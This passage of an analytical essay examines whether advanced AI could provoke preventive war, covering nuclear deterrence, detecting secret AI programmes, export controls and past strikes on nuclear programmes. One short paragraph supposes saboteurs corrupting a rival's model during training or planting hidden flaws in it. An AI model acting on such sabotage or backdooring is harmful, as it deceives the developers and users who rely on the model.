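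Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival gets comparable AI a year or two later, its missiles become cheaper too. But even that delay could matter, because the forces that protect a nuclear deterrent change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish the first in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI sped up research enough, an adversary might find ways to defeat such submarines faster than their owner could modify them.

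This is the most serious difficulty for Fearon, because his reply relies heavily on countermeasures. He accepts that time lags could matter in conventional war, and that how quickly a state restores its nuclear deterrent would depend on its politics and organisation. But a state can send more submarines to sea, disperse its missile trucks or build decoys long before it can design a new submarine. The attacker also has to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, which its rival would see. Lalwani says that a very fast AI takeoff could change the calculation for nuclear deterrence, but that it is very uncertain whether one will happen.

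The Cold War offers some evidence about temporary advantages. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The United States did not attempt a first strike, which would have required destroying the Soviet Union's other nuclear forces as well as its submarines.

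### The limits of a brilliant general

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects an AI that thinks better and faster than any human commander to bring real gains on the battlefield but few easy victories.

An opponent in war tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes guesses wrong. In 1940 Germany defeated France by feinting through the Low Countries and sending its tanks through the Ardennes forest. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AI might have found the same plan and judged its odds better, but the plan would still have been a gamble. And once an army has dug in, spread out and prepared to fall back, even the best plan for breaking through its lines may bring the attacker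 very heavy losses.

An AI-run army's speed would also have limits, because it would constantly need new equipment and could fight only as fast as factories supplied it. A weapon that gives one side an important advantage becomes the other side's main target. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have each answered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Fearon suspects that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because troops who advance across open ground are easier to see and hit than troops who stay under cover.

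Even a decisive victory may not bring political control. The United States easily defeated the armies of Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might make occupation harder, because people could dismiss any message that favoured the occupier as AI-generated. The difficulty of occupation is a good reason to doubt that AI would bring world domination, but it would do little to reassure a government that expected to lose the war, since Saddam Hussein lost power and his life even though the occupation of Iraq went badly.

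Weisiger finds a large AI advantage most plausible in cyberattack. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that such attacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers had too few experts and could not predict what their operations would do. AI can supply much of the missing expertise. Predicting what happens when a foreign power grid fails is harder, because the attacker cannot test it in advance.

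### Acting on a false belief

Even if Fearon and Weisiger are right about AI, war could still break out, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller argues that decision-makers' expectations matter more for deterrence than the actual pace of progress towards AGI, or even its consequences. In the model of decline, the later chance of winning, p2, is the declining state's own forecast. If its leaders think their chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.1 when it will really fall only to 0.55, they may start a war even though the real shift in power gives them no reason to.

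Such a mistake would be easy to make with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes "hype periods", when people overestimate how well a technology works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. A government could overestimate a rival's AI during a hype period and feel pressure to attack. During a trust gap, it might underestimate a real threat and miss the chance to negotiate. The article also suggests that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

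A false belief could do damage well before anyone decides on war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI seems to make nuclear weapons easier to find, every nuclear power will have to take ambiguous warnings of an attack more seriously and move closer to launching at short notice. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions and target each other's AI industries before any of the huge systems he describes is complete. Those preparations would look threatening to the other side even if the original fear was unjustified.

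If AI will not end nuclear deterrence, persuading leaders of this may therefore reduce the risk of war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 430* that for people who expect AI to be enormously powerful, telling leaders so may make preventive attacks more likely, but not telling them seems crazy.

### When would a state actually attack?

Clark was writing about *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025). Burdette and Demelash assume that AGI is coming and examine its political consequences. They identify four variables that affect the pressure for preventive action.

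The pressure for preventive war depends first on the expected power shift, and is greatest when that shift is large, rapid and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through an economy and its armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, but if AI improves itself and changes the military balance within months, waiting looks more dangerous. Prevention also has to be effective, since a state has little reason to bomb data centres if its rival can carry on elsewhere. War is less tempting when the state expects heavy losses, for example because a limited strike could lead to a general war. It is more tempting when conflict seems inevitable. A state that expects its stronger rival to attack it, or to make extreme demands, has more to gain from acting early than one that expects to live with that rival much as Canada lives with the United States.

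Burdette and Demelash expect leaders to risk war only if they foresee a decisive and irreversible loss to enemies intent on destroying them, and believe that force can prevent it without starting a war that would destroy them anyway. A state that meets only the first condition has a strong motive to attack but no useful way to act on it.

They then apply the variables to three scenarios in which pressure for prevention could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is the opposite of the usual view, in which a desperate laggard attacks the leader.

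The finding makes sense in terms of their variables. A state that is behind would have to attack on the basis of a forecast about a technology nobody has built yet, and its rival may be about to become stronger. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, and may be able to use it to attack more effectively and with fewer resources. It also has a definite advantage to lose when the rival catches up. But its new strength may make it less afraid of the rival, particularly if it expects to stay ahead. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

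Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially when policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see two main exceptions. A government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. And because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

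### What the AI of 2026 suggests

Power could shift faster if AI helps improve itself. AI coding agents now do much of the engineering work that goes into new AI, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably an early stage of this self-reinforcing loop. This is evidence that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but how far the loop will accelerate remains uncertain because researchers may still have to wait for chips, electricity and experimental results.

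Military hardware is developing at a more familiar pace. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first of its submarine-hunting radar satellites in 2028, and he forecasts that the collapse in costs will come in the mid-2030s. Mueller assumes that armies and governments will need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. If both are roughly right, a rival would have years of warning before it lost its second-strike capability. Software gives less warning because using it doesn't require building a factory. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws, which could help an attacker confuse or delay a rival's early-warning systems.

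A lead in AI may also not last long. If Anthropic's accusations are right, Chinese companies are already copying its models, and some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think spying could make any advantage temporary. Rapid copying gives the country that is behind less reason to attack, since it can catch up without a war. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that the holder of a monopoly is the likelier attacker, copying may also tempt the leader to attack before it loses its advantage.

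Donald Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant economic competition more than war, but a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a claim that the loser will be at America's mercy. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but warn that an American race to get there first could change that.

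## What happens when a rival's progress is hard to see?

In the model of decline, both states know how far the balance of power will move, and neither can stop it. Real governments have to guess how strong a rival will become, and the rival can often choose whether to build up its power. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid power shifts come from military investment, which a government can decide against, rather than from economic growth that would happen anyway.

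### When arming is a choice

Suppose a rising state can start a weapons programme that will take a year to finish, and its rival can attack in the meantime. Debs and Monteiro find that there is no war if the rival can see everything the rising state does. In the earlier worked example, if the power shift came from a weapons programme, the declining state would attack as soon as the programme began. The rising state would get less from that war than from keeping the existing balance, so it would not start the programme.

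A state that can build up its capabilities in secret may be tempted to try, because once it has finished, its rival would have to live with the new balance of power. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and its target may not have been arming at all. The target's denials are weak evidence of innocence, because a state with a secret programme can deny it too.

The argument that openness keeps the peace assumes that the rising state would rather give up its programme than face an attack. This is plausible for a weapon with no other use but less so for AI, because a government that stopped building data centres would also lose the income and research they bring. If it refuses to stop, a rival that can see its progress clearly will be better able to time an attack.

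### How much does finding nothing reassure?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is running a secret project. The government's intelligence services would detect a real project 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 20% of the time if there were none. By attacking, the government would lose 10 units but, if the project is real, avoid a loss of 100. Attacking is therefore better on average than not attacking whenever the chance of a real project is above 10%.

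The services search and find nothing. To see what the government should now believe, imagine 100 rivals like this one, of which 40 have a project and 60 do not. The services would miss 8 of the 40 and correctly report nothing for 48 of the 60. Of the 56 rivals that look clean, 8 are hiding something, so the chance is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 14%

This is still above 10%, so the government attacks even though it has found nothing. If the services could detect 95% of real projects, they would miss only 2 of the 40. The chance would fall to 2 in 50, or 4%, and the government would not attack.

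| Change to the example | Belief after finding nothing | Belief at which attacking pays | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% | Yes |
| No false alarms | 12% | 10% | Yes |
| 95% detection | 4% | 10% | No |
| 95% detection, and an attack costs only 3 | 4% | 3% | Yes |
| An attack costs 20 | 14% | 20% | No |

Eliminating false alarms is not enough, because the government is worried about projects its intelligence services miss. The benefit of better intelligence can also disappear if attacking has fewer downsides for the government, since even a 4% suspicion is then worth acting on.

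With 80% detection, the government attacks regardless of what its intelligence services report. If its estimates are right, 60% of these attacks hit a state with no secret project. With 95% detection, it attacks only after an alarm, and about a quarter of its attacks (12 in 50) are mistaken.

Better detection also changes the rival's incentives. A rival that will be attacked whether or not it builds anything gains nothing by holding back, and false accusations undermine deterrence in the same way. With 95% detection, building the project raises the rival's risk of attack from 20% to 95%, which gives it a strong reason not to build if it knows how good the government's intelligence is. The example treats the 40% as fixed, but in Debs and Monteiro's model the chance that a state is arming depends on what it expects its rival to do.

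The answer also depends heavily on the government's first guess. If it had started at 30%, it would have ended just below 10% and stayed at peace. In *War and Chance*, Jeffrey Friedman observes that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective. Nobody can measure the chance that a rival has a secret programme the way an insurer measures the chance of a fire.

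### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered a much larger nuclear programme than Western intelligence agencies had known about. The inspectors left in 1998, and in October 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Inspectors returned that November and by early March 2003 had found no evidence of a revival. The United States invaded later that month. After the invasion, investigators established that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

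This case resembles the first row of the table. American officials had seen earlier searches fail, so another search that found nothing did little to reassure them. They also expected a quick, easy war, so attacking seemed worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion. President Bush had said that the United States could not wait for a "smoking gun" that might come as a "mushroom cloud".

Iraq could have made itself easier to inspect, but Saddam Hussein already expected the sanctions to continue whatever he did. He later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was.

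The Iraq war is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years, and a government that has already chosen war will also ignore reassuring reports. Friedman counts Iraq among the cases in which the United States overestimated a danger. If American officials overestimated the danger from the start and gave the inspectors' findings too little weight, poor judgement may explain the war just as well as the difficulty of observing Iraq's weapons programmes does.

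### How long to wait

A government that suspects a rival has a weapons programme can wait before deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear programme that must pass through two stages, with some chance of completing each one in any given period. The watching state sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached and otherwise learns nothing. In one version of the model, it will tolerate a programme in the first stage but would attack one in the second. It therefore attacks when it learns that the second stage has begun, or when it has gone so long without news that it considers further waiting too risky.

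The table applies their formula to a programme with a 30% chance of completing the first stage each year. It shows how strongly the watching state should suspect that the programme has reached the second stage, given that no bomb has appeared.

| Years without news | Second stage is hard (10% chance a year) | Second stage is easy (50% chance a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
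| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

If the second stage is hard, the watching state becomes almost certain that the programme is stuck there. If the second stage is easy, the probability the state assigns to this levels off at about 43%, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a bomb by now.

Bas and Coe find that the watching state waits less time before attacking if the power shift would be larger or the war less damaging. A faster programme usually shortens the wait too, often by so much that the programme becomes less likely to succeed. Some of the resulting wars are mistaken. Unlike the mistaken wars in Debs and Monteiro's model, they target a state that is building a weapon but has made less progress than the attacker fears.

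Better monitoring makes these mistakes rarer, but Bas and Coe warn that it may also encourage proliferation. A government that learns a programme is still at an early stage may relax, and the programme may then succeed before the government checks again.

Bas and Coe also tested the theory on historical programmes. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, across 219 cases, preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of those where intelligence put success less than four years away and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success appeared that close. These percentages rest on very few attacks, since even 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13. Bas and Coe also made some judgement calls, such as leaving out the American and British strikes on Iraq in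 1993 and 1998 because they regarded them as punishment. They report that the results hold without several of the more doubtful cases.

Their model carries over to AI with one important difference. In the model, everyone finds out immediately when a state gets the weapon, for instance because it tests a bomb. But a state could build an advanced AI system without revealing it. A government that has heard nothing for ten years could not conclude that its rival has no such system, because the rival might have finished and kept quiet.

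Uncertainty about future power can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where states know what is coming. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government unsure how far a visible rival will rise can wait and revise its forecast, but waiting is more dangerous if it fears that the rival is hiding something that could be ready next month. A government watching a rival's AI programme faces both kinds of uncertainty.

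### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

The largest AI projects need enormous buildings. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that big data centres can be identified by the chillers that keep their chips from overheating, which owners can hardly hide. Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity fairly closely by combining satellite images with permits and hardware specifications. These sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so a rival has some warning that new capacity is coming.

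Electricity use is another clue. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 such chips, so a cluster of 100,000 on one site should be easy to find. A state could try to generate the power off the grid, and some naval reactors produce enough for a site this size, but it would still have to hide the building.

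A rival could also put its computers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that this could work for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Outsiders could also watch the ships that lay the power cables and the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels.

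Finding the chips themselves is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and its own satellites should do better. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner, which is more than enough for a secret cluster.

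Seeing a data centre does not reveal what it is for. Epoch AI acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. AI companies rent computers from cloud providers, sometimes under secret arrangements. Companies' own statements are also unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with satellite images and found that they did not always match.

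Public sources can also reveal who is working on a project. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses them to identify who in China is working towards general AI. Spies can learn more than public sources reveal, and China may find spying easier than the United States does. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* finds that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories can stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If China sees American progress more clearly than the United States sees China's, the United States is more likely than China to attack over a project that does not exist. Chinese companies narrow this gap by publishing many of their models, but they don't have to publish their best ones.

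AI may make spying less informative. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood governments with disinformation and noise, making human agents more important. Recruiting a well-placed agent in a laboratory can take years, and AI can change a lot in that time.

### What stays hidden

A rival can improve its AI with better algorithms, without building new data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) agrees that governments should closely track a rival's chips, computing power and data centres, but warns that relying mostly on these can mislead them. It recommends also watching for new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from less data. Its main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained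 the model with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed, partly by using better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them.

The surprise of DeepSeek's model did little harm, because DeepSeek published it and anyone could test it. A state that wanted to keep such a discovery secret would have said nothing, and its rival would have kept estimating the state's progress from the chips it had.

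Companies also have unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Before then, outsiders could not test the model, and satellite images of data centres could not have shown what it could do. If Anthropic had not announced it, a foreign government without a spy in the company might not have known that the model existed.

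Small projects will also become more capable if training a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as this happens, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. For example, if the computing power needed fell 13-fold in a year, a project that needs 130 megawatts today would need 10 megawatts, about the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, a year from now. If it fell threefold each year, the same project would reach that limit in a little over two years.

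Hidden progress matters less in a race for the lead than it may seem. A state that wants a decisive lead will probably want as many chips as it can get, because its rivals will also benefit from cheaper AI. A small hidden site is therefore more likely to be behind the most advanced AI than ahead of it, unless its researchers have found a much better algorithm that its rivals lack. Such a site would still be enough for some dangerous uses, such as automated hacking.

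### Can anyone watch closely enough?

AI Frontiers was responding to MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but its objections apply to any government deciding whether to attack. It describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

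Rapid progress makes both errors more likely. If a laboratory could go from a breakthrough to superintelligence within days or weeks, its rivals might not have time to confirm what was happening. A government with alarming but incomplete evidence would have to choose between waiting for more and attacking at once. Its rival could predict this and consider attacking first. The work might also be spread over many laboratories and sites, and the government would have to monitor each one.

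Spying on a laboratory to measure its progress can itself cause trouble, because the copied files can also help the spy's own side catch up, and the laboratory's government can't easily tell which purpose the spy had. A state may also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is. Once its rival knows it does this, signs of slow progress become less reassuring.

These problems are more serious when progress is sudden. Data centres that take years to build and models that companies release every few months give a rival many chances to correct a wrong estimate. But if most of a power shift came from one burst of self-improvement inside an existing data centre, satellite images from before and after might look the same.

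In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more hopeful about detection. It thinks a secret project spread over many sites would very probably be discovered, but it assumes an international agreement with its own monitoring. A government that has to rely on satellites and spies does not have such an agreement.

### Would a faster race be safer?

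Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity. States are most likely to misjudge one another before AGI arrives, she writes, when nobody is sure what anyone else has or intends to do with it. Each takes precautions that look threatening to the others, and some may decide to strike before they fall behind. If AGI came sooner and rivals could observe its arrival, this period would be shorter. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments forecast how a crisis might unfold, so they misread each other less often.

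She recognises that a group of secret, unreliable "almost-AGIs" could make matters worse, and that leaders might trust a system's mistaken forecasts. In response, she proposes combining speed with openness. She assumes that governments and rival companies can track progress from information such as test results and the scale of training, even if designs and data stay secret.

Most of the benefit in this argument comes from openness. In Bas and Coe's model, a faster programme usually leads the watching state to attack sooner. Speed prevents that attack only if the programme finishes before the watching state can react, and that outcome would do little to reassure the watching state.

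Kreps's historical evidence also raises a difficulty. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to show how dangerous uncertainty can be. But the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, so both sides already had the new technology for most of that period. And the Cuban crisis began when American aircraft took clear photographs of Soviet missiles, which removed one kind of uncertainty and brought the two countries closer to war.

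Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection, sees speed as the danger because companies and governments neglect safety and security when they hurry. He and Kreps also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. AI's progress since then makes his forecast look closer than hers. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone tries to shorten it, and governments will have less time to agree on what to show each other.

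Kreps concedes that a state may lose by being open if its rival is not, and suggests small steps, such as revealing how much computing power and energy a project uses. A state with a slow programme has good reason to take these steps, because the evidence would calm its rivals. A state close to a breakthrough does not, because in Bas and Coe's model states attack when they learn that a rival is close. If the slower states open up, their rivals will have more reason to suspect any state that refuses.

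## Would preventive action stop a rival's AI programme?

A government may be sure that a rival's AI programme is dangerous and still have no good way to stop it. It can refuse to sell chips to the rival, secretly sabotage its laboratories or bomb its data centres. Governments have tried similar measures against nuclear programmes for more than eighty years. These measures have often delayed the programmes, but the target has usually adapted.

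### Export controls

The least violent option is to withhold something the rival needs and can't easily make. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The controls left a gap, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed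 sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The people behind this forecast may want the rule relaxed, and the rule is too new to have shown much effect.

Chinese developers have already adapted to the earlier controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has concentrated on spreading cheap models that anyone can download and that perform nearly as well as the best, partly because of the controls. A shortage of chips gives Chinese engineers more reason to get good results from fewer of them, as DeepSeek did with R1, and their government more reason to fund a domestic chip industry. Rhodium also warns that China could retaliate by withholding raw materials and parts that American and allied manufacturers need, such as magnets and batteries.

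Export controls have a great advantage over sabotage and bombing because a government can lift them if it was wrong or if the rival offers a concession. But they are not always a safe substitute for war, as the American oil embargo on Japan showed in 1941.

### Sabotage

Israel tried sabotage against Iraq's nuclear programme before bombing it. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant in the south of France in April 1979, damaging two reactor cores meant for Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. Work on the reactor continued, and Israel bombed it two years later.

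Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-documented case of sabotage by software. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number it had installed. The plant still produced enriched uranium faster over the same months, but far more slowly than its designers intended. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank.

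Experts disagree about how much time Stuxnet bought:

- Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, put the delay at two to three years, according to *Strategic Cyber Effects*.
- Albright's institute later concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium, as the Iran Times reported.
- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks the worm may even have helped Iran on balance.

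The disagreement may be partly about what to measure. The stock of uranium shows what Iran achieved, while Hayden may have been comparing that with what Iran would have achieved if its plant had grown as planned. He had access to secret information that the others lacked, but he also had reason to think well of American covert operations. Even he put the delay at a few years at most, for an operation that took years to prepare. Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target, and Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American power grids with something similar.

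A saboteur might try to corrupt a rival's AI model during training. Developers save copies at intervals, so if they notice the damage quickly, they lose only the work done since the last good copy. Damage that nobody notices for two months could waste two months of training. Delaney points out that a saboteur might also plant hidden flaws in a rival's models, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might then hesitate to use them for anything military. That doubt could persist after any damage is repaired. But a developer that finds an intruder will tighten its security, so the next attempt will probably be harder.

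### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor at Osirak in less than two minutes. Many American officials later believed the raid had spared the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during that war, thanked the pilots in person.

Reiter argues that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms, and only the Israelis estimated that the reactor could produce that much in a year. They put its annual output at about 8 kilograms, while the French estimated about 4, the Iraqis 2 and the CIA 1. To divert enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. French technicians worked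 there every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and put him to work on a bomb. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it built a secret second programme.

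Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, replies that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Without the reactor, it had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved extremely difficult. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had not solved basic problems of bomb design by 1991, so they would have had no weapon by then even without the raid.

Later research supports part of each argument. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a new, secret weapons programme but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. After interviewing Iraqi scientists, she described the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", according to USC Dornsife. A decade after the raid, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

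Whether the raid helped therefore depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he would have built up a weapons programme anyway, the raid helped by forcing him onto the slower route. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, which would support the idea that he was already committed to one. But Reiter's source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggeration. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed, not the raid, ended the programme.

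### Sixteen attacks on nuclear programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, including the one on Osirak. It finds that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. For example, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, an Allied air raid in November 1943 on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research set back production by only a few months. In 1991 some Iraqi sites survived because the United States did not know they existed.

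The clearest success of preventive action is probably Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have tried again. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explain why Syria and Iraq were unusually easy targets. Each had concentrated its programme in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to help after a raid. Iran had spread out its facilities and trained its own experts, so Fuhrmann and Kreps expected bombing to achieve less there.

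Sixteen cases is a small sample, and it probably makes bombing look more effective than it would be elsewhere, because governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed. The United States and China have many data centres and skilled engineers, so their AI programmes are more like Iran's nuclear programme than Syria's.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months; afterwards, it estimated nine to twelve. In May 2026, two months into a second, much larger war, the estimate had not changed, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

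On these figures, the strikes of 2025 added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried, and the war of 2026 added nothing. The estimates leave out any time Iran spends not trying. Iran is not known to have built a bomb in the year and a half since the first strikes. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Rafael Grossi, said in autumn 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected Iran to be able to rebuild fairly quickly. Iran may be afraid of being bombed again, or it may be working somewhere else.

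Nobody outside Iran can be sure which, because the strikes also ended most inspections. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. They now cannot verify the whereabouts of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026). On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and still do not know exactly where it is.

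A strike can make the next one more likely if it ends inspections, because the attacker then finds it harder to rule out a secret project. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. Donald Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, although the opening strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but there was still no settlement in mid-November. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that after six months Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the war was reducing American weapons stocks and political support.

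### What an attack on AI would destroy

The uranium that inspectors lost track of was the easiest part of Iran's programme to move and hide, and model weights are far easier still. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Its owner can keep copies in several countries, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Bombing also doesn't erase what engineers know. A state that lost its best data centre could load a copy of the model onto other machines and continue its research, though more slowly.

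Computers, buildings and power supplies are harder to replace. Large data centres take between one and about four years to build, and chip factories usually take several years. A rival that kept its weights but lost most of its chips could not run as many copies of its models and would struggle to train bigger ones.

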